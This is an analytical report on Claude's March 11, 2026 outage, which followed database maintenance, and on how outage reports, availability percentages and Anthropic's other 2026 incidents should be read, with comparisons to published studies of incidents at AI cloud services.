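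OpenAI isolates workloads by keeping high-priority and low-priority requests on separate database servers, and it separates different products in the same way. This defence would probably have made the most difference. If Anthropic had kept its sign-in records on their own server, and the maintenance had not touched that server, Claude Code and the Console could have kept working while chat was down, as the API did. Anthropic's undated job notice *Staff+ Software Engineer, Databases* describes product and research work as having different performance needs. The role involves building databases for both and scaling them through growth of a hundredfold or more. Separation takes a lot of effort at that pace because each new database needs its own capacity, backups and maintenance.

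**Limits on retries.** OpenAI avoids very short intervals between retries. Google recommends increasing the wait after each failure and adding a random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all try again at the same moment. It also suggests limiting each server's total retries, for example to 60 a minute. Conference slides published by USENIX (2018) instead propose capping retries at 10% of outgoing requests. In the example, that cap would hold the load to about 2,200 attempts a second, compared with 7,400 with three retries per query. The database would still complete only 400 a second, but it would have a much smaller backlog to clear when the storage recovered. These limits don't apply to people pressing refresh, but an error page that appears quickly and shows when to try again can serve the same purpose.

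## What users reported, and how reports are counted

The slow database caused several different problems for users. TechRadar's reporter, who had a free account, waited a long time for each answer and then got an error. A friend got the message "Something went wrong" and a prompt to try again, even though he or she paid for Max 5x, one of Anthropic's more expensive plans.

Later, while the free account was still failing on the web, a colleague's iPhone app worked normally. But the reporter had also had trouble on a mobile device, and some people complained to StatusGator about the mobile app. A partly working database can respond to one person's requests and fail to respond to another's at the same time.

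Many of the people who wrote to StatusGator saw Claude start to respond and then fail. Those requests probably completed their first database queries and stalled at a later one. IsDown also reported in its summary that people couldn't upload files or open their chats.

One Claude Code user reported the error "OAuth error: timeout of 15000ms exceeded" to StatusGator. It meant that the server had not completed the sign-in within the 15-second limit. Sign-ins that would have succeeded more slowly therefore failed too.

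### Developers on Hacker News

Programmers discussed the lockout on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that a site called frontpage copied. One joked that someone at Anthropic had put careless AI-written code into production. Another blamed the hang on the sign-in page's redirect to "localhost", meaning the user's own computer, but a third correctly pointed out that a program running on the user's machine normally finishes a sign-in this way.

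The longest argument was about Anthropic emailing people a sign-in link instead of asking for a password. Critics called this slow and awkward, while others liked having no password to remember or lose. Emailed links may also explain why TechRadar's reporter got an odd message about delivery problems at email providers. A service normally has to create and save a one-time code before sending such a link. If the database couldn't save the code, the sign-in page may have shown the failure as an email problem.

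Users differed in how willing they were to wait. One developer wrote that 30 minutes of trouble was tolerable but that at about two hours it was time to look for alternatives. That developer used the wait to add support for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to a project built around Claude Code. Another had Codex read the saved Claude Code conversations and continued from there. A third tried GitHub's Copilot and decided it was better to wait for Claude Code.

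Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, posted the postmortem in the thread under the name Palcu. He apologised and thanked people for their patience while the company dealt with "the influx of new users" and scaled up its systems. He mentioned the growth and the database failure together on the day of the outage, but did not blame the growth for the failure.

The thread also gives a rough check on when service returned, with comment times estimated by counting back from Palcuie's comment. At about 17:30 UTC, one user wrote that Claude was still down. About ten minutes later, another said they had got back in roughly half an hour earlier, which is close to Anthropic's recovery time of 17:11. StatusGator received its last reports at 17:47. Some people may have regained access later than others, or may have been slow to try again.

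### The Downdetector figures

News articles usually measure an outage using reports from Downdetector, a website where anyone can report a problem with a service. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (Cetin, 2021), a bachelor's thesis, describes how the site works. Downdetector collects reports in 15-minute intervals, mostly from its visitors but also from sources such as Twitter, and flags a failure when the count rises rapidly above a baseline. Help text attributed to Downdetector defines the baseline as the average number of reports at that time of day over the previous year.

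For March 11, reporters published five readings. The first, third and fourth in this table come from TechRadar and the second from Windows Report.

| Time (UTC) | Reports | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14:29 | over 1,400 | one 15-minute interval |
| not given | over 1,700 | one 15-minute interval |
| 15:33 | 1,387 | one 15-minute interval |
| after 15:44 | just over 900 | one 15-minute interval |
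| 16:19 | over 10,000 | running total |

A running total can't fall, so the readings that dropped from 1,400 to 900 must be counts for a short period. The figure of 10,000 can't be the same kind of count, because reports would have had to jump about sevenfold within 46 minutes of the 15:33 reading, when TechRadar's reporter was watching them decline.

As a total, however, 10,000 is consistent with the smaller readings. It would mean an average of 1,250 reports in each of the eight 15-minute intervals between 14:15 and 16:15, which is between the lowest and highest of those readings. According to Downdetector's *What does the line graph indicate?*, its chart covers 24 hours, so the total may also include reports from before the outage. If so, the average during the outage was a little lower.

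The Windows Report figure is harder to explain. The article quotes Anthropic's notice of 15:44, but by then the count was falling. The writer probably took the reading earlier and then added the later notices. The figure could also come from a version of the site for another country.

The same confusion affects other outages. *Claude AI crashes repeatedly as Pentagon ban sparks massive user surge*, an article about the failures of March 2, gives 1,952 US reports as the total for 24 hours. But Ookla, which owns Downdetector, counted 192,773 US reports about Claude in March, or about 6,200 a day, according to nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* (2026). March 2 had three separate waves of errors, so it is unlikely to have had less than a third of the average, and 1,952 was probably the count for one interval. Comparing it with the 10,000 reports of March 11 would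 wrongly suggest that the later outage was five times as bad.

The 14:29 reading came 12 minutes after the official onset and 15 minutes before Anthropic's first notice. In those first 12 minutes, well over a thousand people had apparently found Claude broken and reported it on another website. This suggests a sudden failure, as does the 14:17 start of IsDown's user reports. Downdetector probably had more than 2,000 reports by the time Anthropic posted its notice.

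### Reports and people

These figures don't show how many people were affected, because most people who can't use a website never report it, and the share who do is unknown. If reports continued at about 900 per interval after 16:19, the total would have reached roughly 13,000 by 17:11. That would mean 1.3 million people were affected if one in 100 reported the problem, or 13 million if one in 1,000 did.

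Some reports shouldn't count. Cetin points out that the fault may lie in the user's own device or connection. People may also blame the wrong service, especially when several fail close together. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* describes a day in early September 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of each other.

It is unclear whether one person can add several reports to the count. Cetin, whose data end in 2020, warned that a user could report the same failure twice. According to help text attributed to Downdetector, only a person's first report about a company counts. Downdetector may have changed its rule since 2020.

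If each person is counted only once, reports will fall during a long outage even when nothing has improved, because those who noticed early have already reported it. TechRadar's reporter took the drop to about 900 reports as a possible sign of recovery. Claude had come back for a colleague, but the drop alone was weak evidence.

The number of reports also depends on the time of day. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis et al., 2025) describes a major failure at the code-hosting site GitHub on July 13, 2020. GitHub began investigating at 04:06 UTC, early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States, and at first nobody reported a problem. Reports rose as people started work, then fell as GitHub finished its repairs. The March 11 outage began during working hours in both New York and London, so many people were there to notice it. The same database failure ten hours earlier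 might have produced a much smaller peak in reports.

User reports are better at confirming that a failure was serious. Talluri and colleagues compared official incidents with reports on Outage.Report, a site similar to Downdetector. The reports matched four of GitHub's five major incidents and two of Amazon Web Services' four, but many minor incidents had no matching reports. They also found that providers rate most of their failures as low in severity, while user reports suggest moderate severity. This makes the "Minor" label on March 11 less surprising.

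The reports contain little detail about what broke. On Outage.Report, about two-thirds of the complaints about GitHub were simply "Website Down". Cetin discarded Downdetector's breakdown of symptoms because it was the same for every failure a provider had over three years. Free-text complaints such as those StatusGator quotes are more useful, though a monitoring company chooses which ones to publish.

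ThousandEyes, which sells automated monitoring, argues that crowdsourced reports can be inaccurate. It instead measures network traffic and application servers from many locations. Duplicate reports and sleeping users don't distort these measurements, but a test can detect a failure only if it uses the part that is broken. A test that only loaded the Claude.ai home page might have missed the sign-in failure on March 11.

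Outsiders can't easily recheck the day's figures because, according to Talluri and colleagues, most data on crowdsourced outage sites stays public for less than a day. Downdetector also blocked their attempts to collect its data, so their data from the site ends in December 2020. The public record for March 11 is mostly what journalists happened to write down.

### Ookla's study of 471 days

In June 2026, Ookla, which has the full record of user reports, published a study of AI outages by its analyst Luke Kehoe. The study covers US reports from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026 for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. People filed 3.7 million reports about the six services in those 471 days.

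Kehoe counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. According to nocode.tech, Kehoe calculated the median over the full period. The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

According to *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), ICTbusiness' summary of Ookla's study, Claude's 39 days clustered around surges in demand, new model releases and unstable periods as use of Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic product, grew quickly. Ookla didn't trace them to any single failure. Claude received 314,996 reports in the quarter, with nearly three times as many in March as in February.

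These numbers are small next to those for the largest failures in the study. Amazon Web Services received 315,342 reports for one incident on October 20, 2025, slightly more than Claude received in three months. ChatGPT had 67,567 on December 2 and 55,039 on February 4. Claude's 39 days averaged at most 8,077 reports each, which is the total for the whole quarter divided by 39.

### How growth lowers the threshold

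The rule sensibly adjusts for the size of each service, since ten thousand reports are a worse sign for a service with a few million users than for ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million a week. But it doesn't account for growth during the study, and Claude grew enormously.

According to ICTbusiness, Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025. That is about 195 of the 471 days. The median is the 236th-lowest day, so the near-empty days fill most of the places below it. Only 41 of the 276 later days are needed to reach the middle:

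236 − 195 = 41, and 41 ÷ 276 ≈ 15%

Claude's median is therefore roughly the level of a quiet day after mid-July, and about 85% of the days since then were busier. If the study had begun in mid-July, the median would have been the level of an ordinary day in that period, and the threshold would have been higher.

Coverage of the study doesn't give Claude's median, but the published totals set an upper limit on it. Since all 39 days exceeded the threshold, the threshold must be below 8,077 reports and the median below 808. The true figures are lower still, because the other 51 days of the quarter had reports too. ChatGPT's highest monthly median was 2,157 reports a day, in April 2025, and a year later it was 1,166, according to ICTbusiness. If its median for the full period lies between those two, ChatGPT needed between about 11,700 and 21,600 reports in a day to qualify.

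The number of disruption days counted in March depends heavily on the comparison period. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) gives Claude's daily average for the month as 2,830 reports, but the monthly total works out to about 6,200 a day. The smaller figure is probably the median, with a few very bad days pulling up the mean. Measured against that figure, a disruption day would need more than 28,300 reports, ten times as many. Seven such days would require more reports than Claude received all month, so March could have had at most six.

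Growth in use also distorts the comparison between the two years. In early 2025 Claude had so few reports that it could hardly have had a disruption day, and Gemini had none, so the six disruption days that quarter must have come from ChatGPT and Copilot. A year later those two had five between them. The rise from six to 51 came almost entirely from Claude and Gemini, whose use was growing fastest, so it is weak evidence that AI services in general became less reliable.

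Claude's users ran into more trouble in early 2026. Reports nearly tripled from February to March, an increase that doesn't depend on the threshold used to define a disruption day. Without the number of users, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from more frequent failures and how much from more people encountering each failure.

March 11 was very probably one of the 39 disruption days, though the coverage doesn't list them. If the 10,000 reports counted by 16:19 were from the US, they already exceeded the highest threshold Claude could have had, almost an hour before the outage ended. The same number of reports would probably not have been enough to make it a disruption day for ChatGPT.

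## Claude's other outages in 2026 and its availability figures

The March 11 outage was the second in ten days to stop people from signing in to Claude, and sign-ins failed on at least five more days before the end of April. If one weakness caused all of these failures, the database maintenance on the afternoon of March 11 only exposed it, and repairing the database would have done little to prevent the next failure.

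The table compares the March 11 outage with eight other failures from the same eight weeks. The durations for March 2, March 3 and April 15 run from Anthropic's first notice to its last, because the company did not say when the failures began and ended. The March 27 duration runs from the first notice to the completed repair. The details for April 8, 10 and 13 come from *What Complex Failure Modes at Anthropic and X Reveal*, an analysis by Hicks and Collins published by the monitoring firm ThousandEyes.

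| Date | Duration | Products affected | Stated cause | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 238 min | Claude.ai, Console, Claude Code, some API methods | "unprecedented demand" | Anthropic, to the press |
| March 3 | at least 88 min | Claude.ai, Console, Claude Code | none | – |
| March 11 | 174 min | Claude.ai, sign-in to Claude Code and the Console | database slowed after maintenance | Anthropic, postmortem |
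| March 26–27 | 571 min on March 27 | all of these and the API | network fault inside the serving system | Anthropic, postmortem |
| April 8 | not given | one model, Sonnet 4.6 | fault in the model's backend | Hicks and Collins |
| April 10 | not given | some models, but not Opus | fault in the inference layer | Hicks and Collins |
| April 13 | about an hour | sign-in | authentication failure | Hicks and Collins |
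| April 15 | 169 min | Claude.ai, Console, Claude Code sign-in, briefly the API | none | – |
| April 28 | 78 min | Claude.ai, Console, Claude Code, API | none beyond "authentication errors" | Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) |

Anthropic has published a technical cause for only two of the nine outages. On March 11 a database was slow, but the API kept working. On March 27 a network fault disrupted communication between parts of the system that runs the models, so developers using the API got errors along with everyone else. ThousandEyes identified which layer failed on the three April days it examined, but not why.

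The March 27 outage lasted much longer than the March 11 one but was less complete. Sonnet 4.6 recovered at noon UTC and Opus 4.6 at 13:40, although Anthropic did not finish the repair until 16:30. For a while only about 0.4% of Opus requests were failing, which the company still considered high. The trouble may have started the evening before. According to Pingoru (2026), a tracker that copies status notices, Anthropic identified a low rate of errors in the same two models at 23:06 UTC on March 26 and closed that incident at 00:49. The postmortem dates the fault to "March 26–27", which would fit an earlier start, but the dates could also reflect California time, since the first notice of the long incident, at 06:59 UTC, went up just before midnight there on March 26.

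The March 2 outage was more like the one on March 11. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the problem to Claude.ai and "the login/logout paths" within about half an hour, and that most people who complained had seen errors while logging in. The incident page gives no cause. In a statement reported in GMT8 Press' *Claude from Anthropic and related application services were temporarily suspended* (2026), Anthropic mentioned "unprecedented demand" over the previous week. Free users had grown by more than 60% since January, paying subscribers had more than doubled since October, and a dispute with the US Department of Defense over military uses of Claude had recently brought in more users. Many new users means many sign-ins, so demand could well have overloaded the login path, but the statement did not say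 that it caused the outage.

Anthropic was investigating errors in Opus 4.6 about an hour after it closed the March 2 incident. At 03:15 UTC on March 3, the evening of March 2 in California, it began investigating errors across several products, according to its *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026).

Another incident occurred the day after the database failure and lasted about an hour and a half. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) describes it as a repeat of a problem from earlier that day. The database probably did not cause it, because the incident involved a single model and affected the API, which had not needed the database on March 11.

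The outage on March 25 may have been more sudden than the one on March 11. Claude.ai failed at 13:45 UTC, and Downdetector's count of user reports rose from 150 to over 5,300 within ten minutes, according to AI Productivity's *Claude Has Had Eight Major Outages in March Alone* (2026). Twelve minutes into the March 11 outage, the count was about 1,400. Anthropic closed the March 25 incident after about two hours, again without giving a cause.

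### How ThousandEyes tests Claude from outside

ThousandEyes runs synthetic tests rather than waiting for people to complain. Small programs in many locations contact a website on a fixed schedule, much as a browser would. A typical test looks up the site's address, opens a connection, sets up encryption and asks for a page, recording how long each step takes and which response code comes back.

If a test fails at the address lookup or the connection, the problem is probably in the network. If both succeed but the server returns an error, the problem is beyond the network. On April 13 the tests showed a raised rate of HTTP 500 errors from Claude.ai, which a server sends when something inside it has gone wrong. Hicks and Collins therefore concluded that Anthropic's backend had failed, rather than users' connections to it.

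Hicks and Collins used the same method on an outage at the social network X on April 2, which many reports blamed on Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. X's address still resolved, the routes to its servers were intact and Cloudflare was working, which left X's own software as the remaining possible cause. Hicks and Collins think people blamed Cloudflare because its name was familiar.

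On March 11, a test of this kind would probably have shown normal connections followed by slow pages or server errors. That would have ruled out a network problem and pointed to Anthropic's systems, but it would not have identified the cause, because a slow database, an overloaded web server and a bad software release can all look the same from outside.

On April 10, Opus kept working while other models returned errors, so Hicks and Collins infer that Anthropic runs different classes of model on separate groups of machines. The recovery on June 5 supports this inference. Five models failed in one incident, and Anthropic lists a different recovery time for each, from 15:25 UTC for Opus 4.6 to 17:29 UTC for Opus 4.5. The models evidently shared something that could fail, but engineers could restore them one at a time.

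### Why sign-ins kept failing

Hicks and Collins count the three April incidents as three separate kinds of failure. Across March and April, though, sign-in failures recurred, on March 2, 11, 18 and 22 and on April 13, 15 and 28.

The April 15 outage most closely resembles the one on March 11. Errors began on Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code, but the API soon recovered, at 8:01 a.m. in California. (This was 15:01 UTC. Anthropic's notice mistakenly gives 16:01 UTC, which was 41 minutes after the notice was posted.) Afterward, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026), people already logged in to Claude Code could keep using it, but new logins failed and Claude.ai and the Console were down. What worked and what failed was almost the same as on March 11. Another database fault could have caused this, but so could any failure in the software that issues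 sign-in tokens.

The April 28 outage shows that the API was not fully insulated from such failures. Anthropic reported API errors ten minutes after its first notice about Claude.ai, and later described them as authentication errors. On March 11, the records needed to check API keys were probably in a different database from the one that slowed down. On April 28, a component that chat and the API share seems to have failed, perhaps a service that checks credentials for all of Anthropic's products. Separate databases would not have protected the API from such a failure.

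The number of sign-in failures makes some common weakness in Anthropic's sign-in system plausible, but the failures on the other dates do not show that the same database was to blame. Sign-in depends on several other systems, including web servers, a database and, for many users, email, and a fault in any of them can stop it. People also notice sign-in failures immediately. Hicks and Collins describe the April 13 outage as highly visible but relatively contained.

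### The shortage of computing power

Many journalists had a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had too few chips for its customers. The best evidence for a shortage came on April 20, when Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon and acknowledged that consumer growth had hurt reliability and performance for Free, Pro, Max and Team users, "especially during peak hours". Its annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion.

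The Information attributed Claude's declining uptime to server capacity that was not keeping up with demand. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes frequent outages from mid-February and business customers who left because of them. One was David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, who preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. Renting more chips at short notice was expensive, as the hourly market price for one of Nvidia's newest chips had risen 48% in two months, to $4.08.

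Fortune (2026) judged that Anthropic was in the most difficult position of the AI companies because it had probably grown much faster than it expected. The article also mentioned an internal OpenAI memo that called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing power a "strategic misstep". The memo deserves less weight because OpenAI was competing for the same customers.

Anthropic responded by rationing its computing capacity and buying more. In late March it changed its session limits, which cap how much a subscriber can use Claude in one stretch, and temporarily doubled usage allowances during off-peak hours to spread the load. In May, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code on paid plans, stopped lowering the limits at peak times for Pro and Max subscribers, and let API customers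 send more requests to Opus models.

New capacity made this possible. SpaceX agreed to provide all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month. The April deal with Amazon covered up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom were due to start arriving in 2027. By October, Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the filing for the company's stock-market listing.

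None of this directly explains the March 11 outage. The scarce chips run the models, whereas an application database runs on ordinary processors and disks, which are much easier to rent. A shortage of AI chips also can't stop people from signing in, because that doesn't require a model.

The API kept working, but that does not rule out a chip shortage, because a company short of chips might prioritize API customers over chat users. In its April statement, Anthropic named Free, Pro, Max and Team users as affected, but not API customers. For the March 11 outage, however, the sign-in failures and the postmortem both point to the database.

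A shortage of chips fits some of the other incidents better, particularly those in which several models returned errors at busy times. It could also have made unrelated faults last longer. Hicks and Collins point out that an ordinary web company can move its traffic to spare machines when some fail, but that AI chips are specialised, expensive and seldom idle. Anthropic ended the March 27 failure by moving work to healthy machines. If few were free, that may partly explain why the failure lasted more than nine hours.

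### Growth and software changes as indirect causes

Growth could still have contributed to March 11 through the database itself. More users means more records and more queries, which leave less spare capacity for maintenance. Suppose, to take invented figures, that users' requests needed 50% of a database's storage capacity in January and a maintenance job needed another 30%. If both then grew by 60%, in line with the number of free users, they would together need

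1.6 × (50% + 30%) = 128%

of the capacity by March. A job that engineers had done many times without trouble would now overload the database, even though they followed exactly the same procedure. This would reconcile Anthropic's word "routine" with the severity of the failure, and it fits what its engineer Palcuie wrote that month about having to make fixes on systems already in use. It remains a guess, because Anthropic has not said how full the database was or how much work the maintenance involved.

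If growth caused many of the failures, they should also have been more common when Claude was busiest. Hicks has noticed that problems tend to cluster when European and American traffic overlap. Of the seven failures in the table with a known starting time, three (March 11, April 13 and April 15) began while offices in both London and New York were open. Chance would produce about one, but seven is a very small sample. Engineers also tend to make changes during working hours, so a cluster then would not show whether load or changes caused the failures.

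Hicks and Collins also suspect a change, the rollout of Sonnet 4.6, behind the April incidents, though they acknowledge that Anthropic has not confirmed this. This explanation is not very persuasive. Customers were already getting errors from Sonnet 4.6 on March 12, so by April 8 it had been in service for at least 27 days, and the sign-in failure of April 13 did not involve the models at all.

There is better evidence that changes in general contributed to the outages. Anthropic traced its January failures to mismatched settings on its servers, and the March 11 outage followed maintenance. In both cases, the company's own work on its systems preceded the failure. A company growing this fast has to upgrade, move and reconfigure its systems more often, and each change could break something. Growth is therefore a plausible common background to the year's outages, though knowing this doesn't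 help engineers much in preventing the next one.

If growth and scarce chips were the main problem, failures should have become rarer as new capacity arrived and growth slowed, and eventually they did. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) counts 36 incidents in each of April and May, 43 in June, 44 in July, 22 in August and 9 in September. The SpaceX chips were due by early June, but the number of incidents stayed high for about two more months. The later drop coincided with slower growth. According to Mowshowitz, revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow for Anthropic but would be fast for most companies. Anthropic's engineers may also have been fixing weak points all summer, or the company may have become less inclined to post notices about small faults.

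### Availability from March to September

Availability percentages take account of how long outages last, whereas in incident counts a five-minute error in one model counts the same as a three-hour outage. Anthropic's status page shows the percentages for only the last 90 days, so older figures are available only where someone copied them. The API figures for April come from The Decoder's summary and from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

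| 90 days ending | Claude.ai | Claude API | Claude Code | Copied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 99.23% | 99.28% | – | AI Productivity |
| April 8 | – | 98.95% | – | The Decoder |
| late April | – | about 99.05% | – | Uptime Institute |
| June 10 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% | Anthropic's page itself |
| August 26 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% | Anthropic's page itself |
| September 4 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.44% | Notebookcheck |

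The lowest figure for Claude.ai, 98.82%, is equivalent to 25.5 hours of complete outage in 90 days. By September 4 that had roughly halved, to 13 hours. The equivalent for the API fell from 22.7 hours in the 90 days ending April 8 to 10.8 hours in the 90 days ending September 4. The improvement over the summer compares mostly separate periods, since the June and August windows share only about two weeks. The slight rise between August 26 and September 4 means little, because those windows share most of their days.

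These are poor figures for a service that businesses depend on. Established cloud providers typically aim for 99.99%, according to The Decoder, and Uptime Institute calls the API's spring figure substandard for enterprise use. On September 4, OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.94% for its API, according to Notebookcheck. Each company decides how to label its own incidents, so a small gap would mean little, but Claude's API had 10.8 hours of downtime against 1.3 for OpenAI's, which is a large gap.

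March 11 accounts for very little of this. There are 129,600 minutes in 90 days, so the outage could have cost Claude.ai at most

174 ÷ 129,600 ≈ 0.13 percentage points

If Anthropic marked it as a partial outage, which Atlassian's rule counts at 30%, it lowered the availability figure by only 0.04 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't explain on its status page how it weights outages.

Anthropic may have labeled the March 11 outage a "partial outage", judging by the availability figures for March 25. Chat was then only 0.05 percentage points below the API, a difference of 65 minutes. The March 11 outage affected chat but not the API, so by itself it would have created a gap of 174 minutes if fully counted, or 52 minutes at the 30% rate for partial outages. The actual gap is much closer to 52 minutes. This is weak evidence at best, because failures that affected only the API would have narrowed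 the gap, and other chat failures that month would have widened it.

Claude.ai's worst known availability figure of the year, from June 10, does not include the March 11 outage, because the 90-day window then began on about March 12. Later failures reduced availability more than that outage did.

Other incidents also contributed to the API's decline in early spring. Its availability figure dropped by 0.33 points between March 25 and April 8, so those two weeks added at least seven hours of counted downtime. The March 27 network fault lasted 571 minutes but would have added less than three hours at the rate for partial outages. Unless other failures made up the difference, Anthropic must have marked at least part of that incident as a major outage.

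Because of the weighting, users could have had trouble for much longer than the percentages imply. According to Pingoru, Claude.ai had an open incident for 92 hours in April and May alone, while Anthropic's availability figure for the whole window to June 10 is equivalent to only 25.5 hours of full outage. Part of the difference is because Anthropic often keeps an incident open for a while after service recovers to check that the repair worked.

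Other counting rules can give very different figures. On October 23, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* (2026) gave Claude's 90-day uptime as 85.33%, equivalent to 13 days without service. The site lists one Console incident that stayed open for six days and four hours. If it counted all of that time as downtime, the incident would account for nearly half of those 13 days, although most people using Claude that week would have noticed nothing wrong.

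Availability figures also leave out some ways a service can get worse. A subscriber who reached a tightened usage limit in March could not use Claude for a while, but the service was officially up. Such limits can keep a shortage from causing errors, so that it never appears in the figures. The figures also don't measure the quality of answers. In the spring, Axios reported that some developers believed Opus 4.6 had become worse and accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading it. Their view was based on perception rather than measurement, but Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 described three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for some users while it continued to reply.

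### From September to December

No one appears to have copied Anthropic's availability percentages for any date after September 4, so the autumn record consists mainly of incidents. These were less frequent than in late spring. Anthropic's log lists 27 incidents for the 15 days to June 10, at least ten of them errors in particular models, and nine for November 3 to 17.

Large failures continued even as incidents became less frequent. On the morning of November 13, users had trouble signing in to Claude.ai and Claude Code for about two hours. Anthropic began investigating a broader failure 71 minutes after closing that incident. McNeal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* that the broader failure affected Claude.ai, the API, Claude Code and the connectors that link Claude to other software. Anthropic closed the second incident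 two and a half hours after its first notice and gave no cause for either failure. Connectors to Microsoft's office software were already failing because of a separate outage at Microsoft.

The November 13 failure also disrupted scheduled tasks. By then, people could schedule tasks for Claude to carry out while they did something else. Just before closing the incident, Anthropic warned that these tasks could run more than two hours late and that some had not run at all. Someone who was away from the computer for the entire outage could still have returned to find that work had not been done.

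outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), a page saved nine minutes into that failure, counts 47 incidents across Anthropic's products in 90 days, spread over 41 of them, with a median duration of 42 minutes. By that measure March 11 lasted about four times as long as an ordinary incident. Other trackers disagree about what is ordinary. APIStatus.watch gives a typical duration of 71 minutes and Pingoru four hours, although all three draw on Anthropic's notices. They cover different months and products, and some may count the time an incident remained open after the service had recovered.

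Judging by its notices, Anthropic diagnosed a failure on November 23 much faster than the one on March 11. Requests to all its main models, including those sent through the API, began returning errors. Eight minutes after its first notice, the company announced that it had found the cause, and it deployed a fix 10 minutes later, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). On March 11 it had taken 155 minutes to announce the cause. The tracker did not classify Claude as normal on November 23 until 78 minutes after the first notice.

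The most recent incident, on December 2, was narrower. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) records that for 74 minutes Anthropic was slow to apply credits that customers had bought. Claude was working, but some people who had just paid to continue using it still could not. Anthropic labelled this "degraded performance", which does not lower the availability figure under Atlassian's rule.

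## What studies of AI service incidents find

Slow storage is rarely the cause in published studies of AI service failures, partly because most of these studies cover the systems that run the models, not the application around them. The March 11 outage's length and its origin in the provider's own routine work were less unusual.

### Internal and public records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. These records, which outsiders never see, include engineers' discussions, root causes and repairs. The team collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, then classified a much smaller set of severe ones by hand. Company policy prevented them from publishing the size of that set, so readers can't convert the paper's percentages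 into numbers of incidents.

| Main cause | Share of severe incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | worn-out GPUs, network and storage faults |
| Configuration | 24.5% | wrong, missing or incompatible settings |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | errors that the software fails to handle |
| Customers' own mistakes | 14.1% | badly formed queries that overload a service |
| Operation errors | 12.7% | expired credentials, outdated components |

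Two researchers labelled the incidents independently. In the best of several rounds, their agreement on causes was 0.93 out of 1 after correcting for chance.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) also examines Microsoft incidents, but its sample is newer and narrower, with 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models. It attributes 60% of them to the inference engine (the software that loads a model and processes requests), 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operational problems such as badly set alerts.

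The two sets of shares aren't directly comparable. Ranganathan and colleagues count timeouts as a root cause, and timeouts make up about a quarter of their incidents. Chen and colleagues treat slow responses as a symptom and look for the cause of the delay.

For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected every incident report that three AI companies had posted on their status pages up to August 2024. OpenAI had posted 365, Anthropic 141 and the chatbot company Character.AI 36. The researchers could not classify the causes because the companies seldom stated them. Only two of Anthropic's reports had a postmortem, compared with 29 of OpenAI's. By that standard, the two sentences Anthropic published on March 11 were more than its customers could usually expect.

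*Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract facts from 3,087 reports by Amazon, Microsoft and Google about their cloud services. Only Microsoft's 127 reports gave root causes in enough detail to classify. On a hand-labelled sample of those, the best model chose the same cause as the human labellers 74% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but they can't recover a cause that a company left out.

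### Where a slow database fits

In Chen and colleagues' classification, the closest match to March 11 is "storage issues", which include slow reads and writes and account for 4.7% of severe incidents. Another 17.8% are "infrastructure maintenance issues", which, despite the name, means failing hardware and not maintenance work that went wrong.

The study mentions one outage that began during maintenance, when engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed. Chen and colleagues classified it as a misconfiguration. Depending on what Anthropic's engineers did, the March 11 outage could therefore count as a storage issue, a misconfiguration or an operation error. Chen and colleagues gave each incident only one label, so under their system the label could reflect either the slow database or the mistake that caused it.

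Storage faults are even rarer in the 2025 sample, at about one incident in 156. One other incident involved Redis, a program that keeps data in fast memory. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared first in its summary. Under that rule, March 11 would count as an infrastructure failure, because Anthropic mentions the slow database before the maintenance.

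However, their sample might not include outages like the one on March 11. The platform they describe receives requests, distributes them and runs the models. They don't mention user accounts or saved chats as part of it, so a fault in the database that holds those would probably appear in another team's records. Their figures are therefore of little use for estimating how often application databases fail at AI companies.

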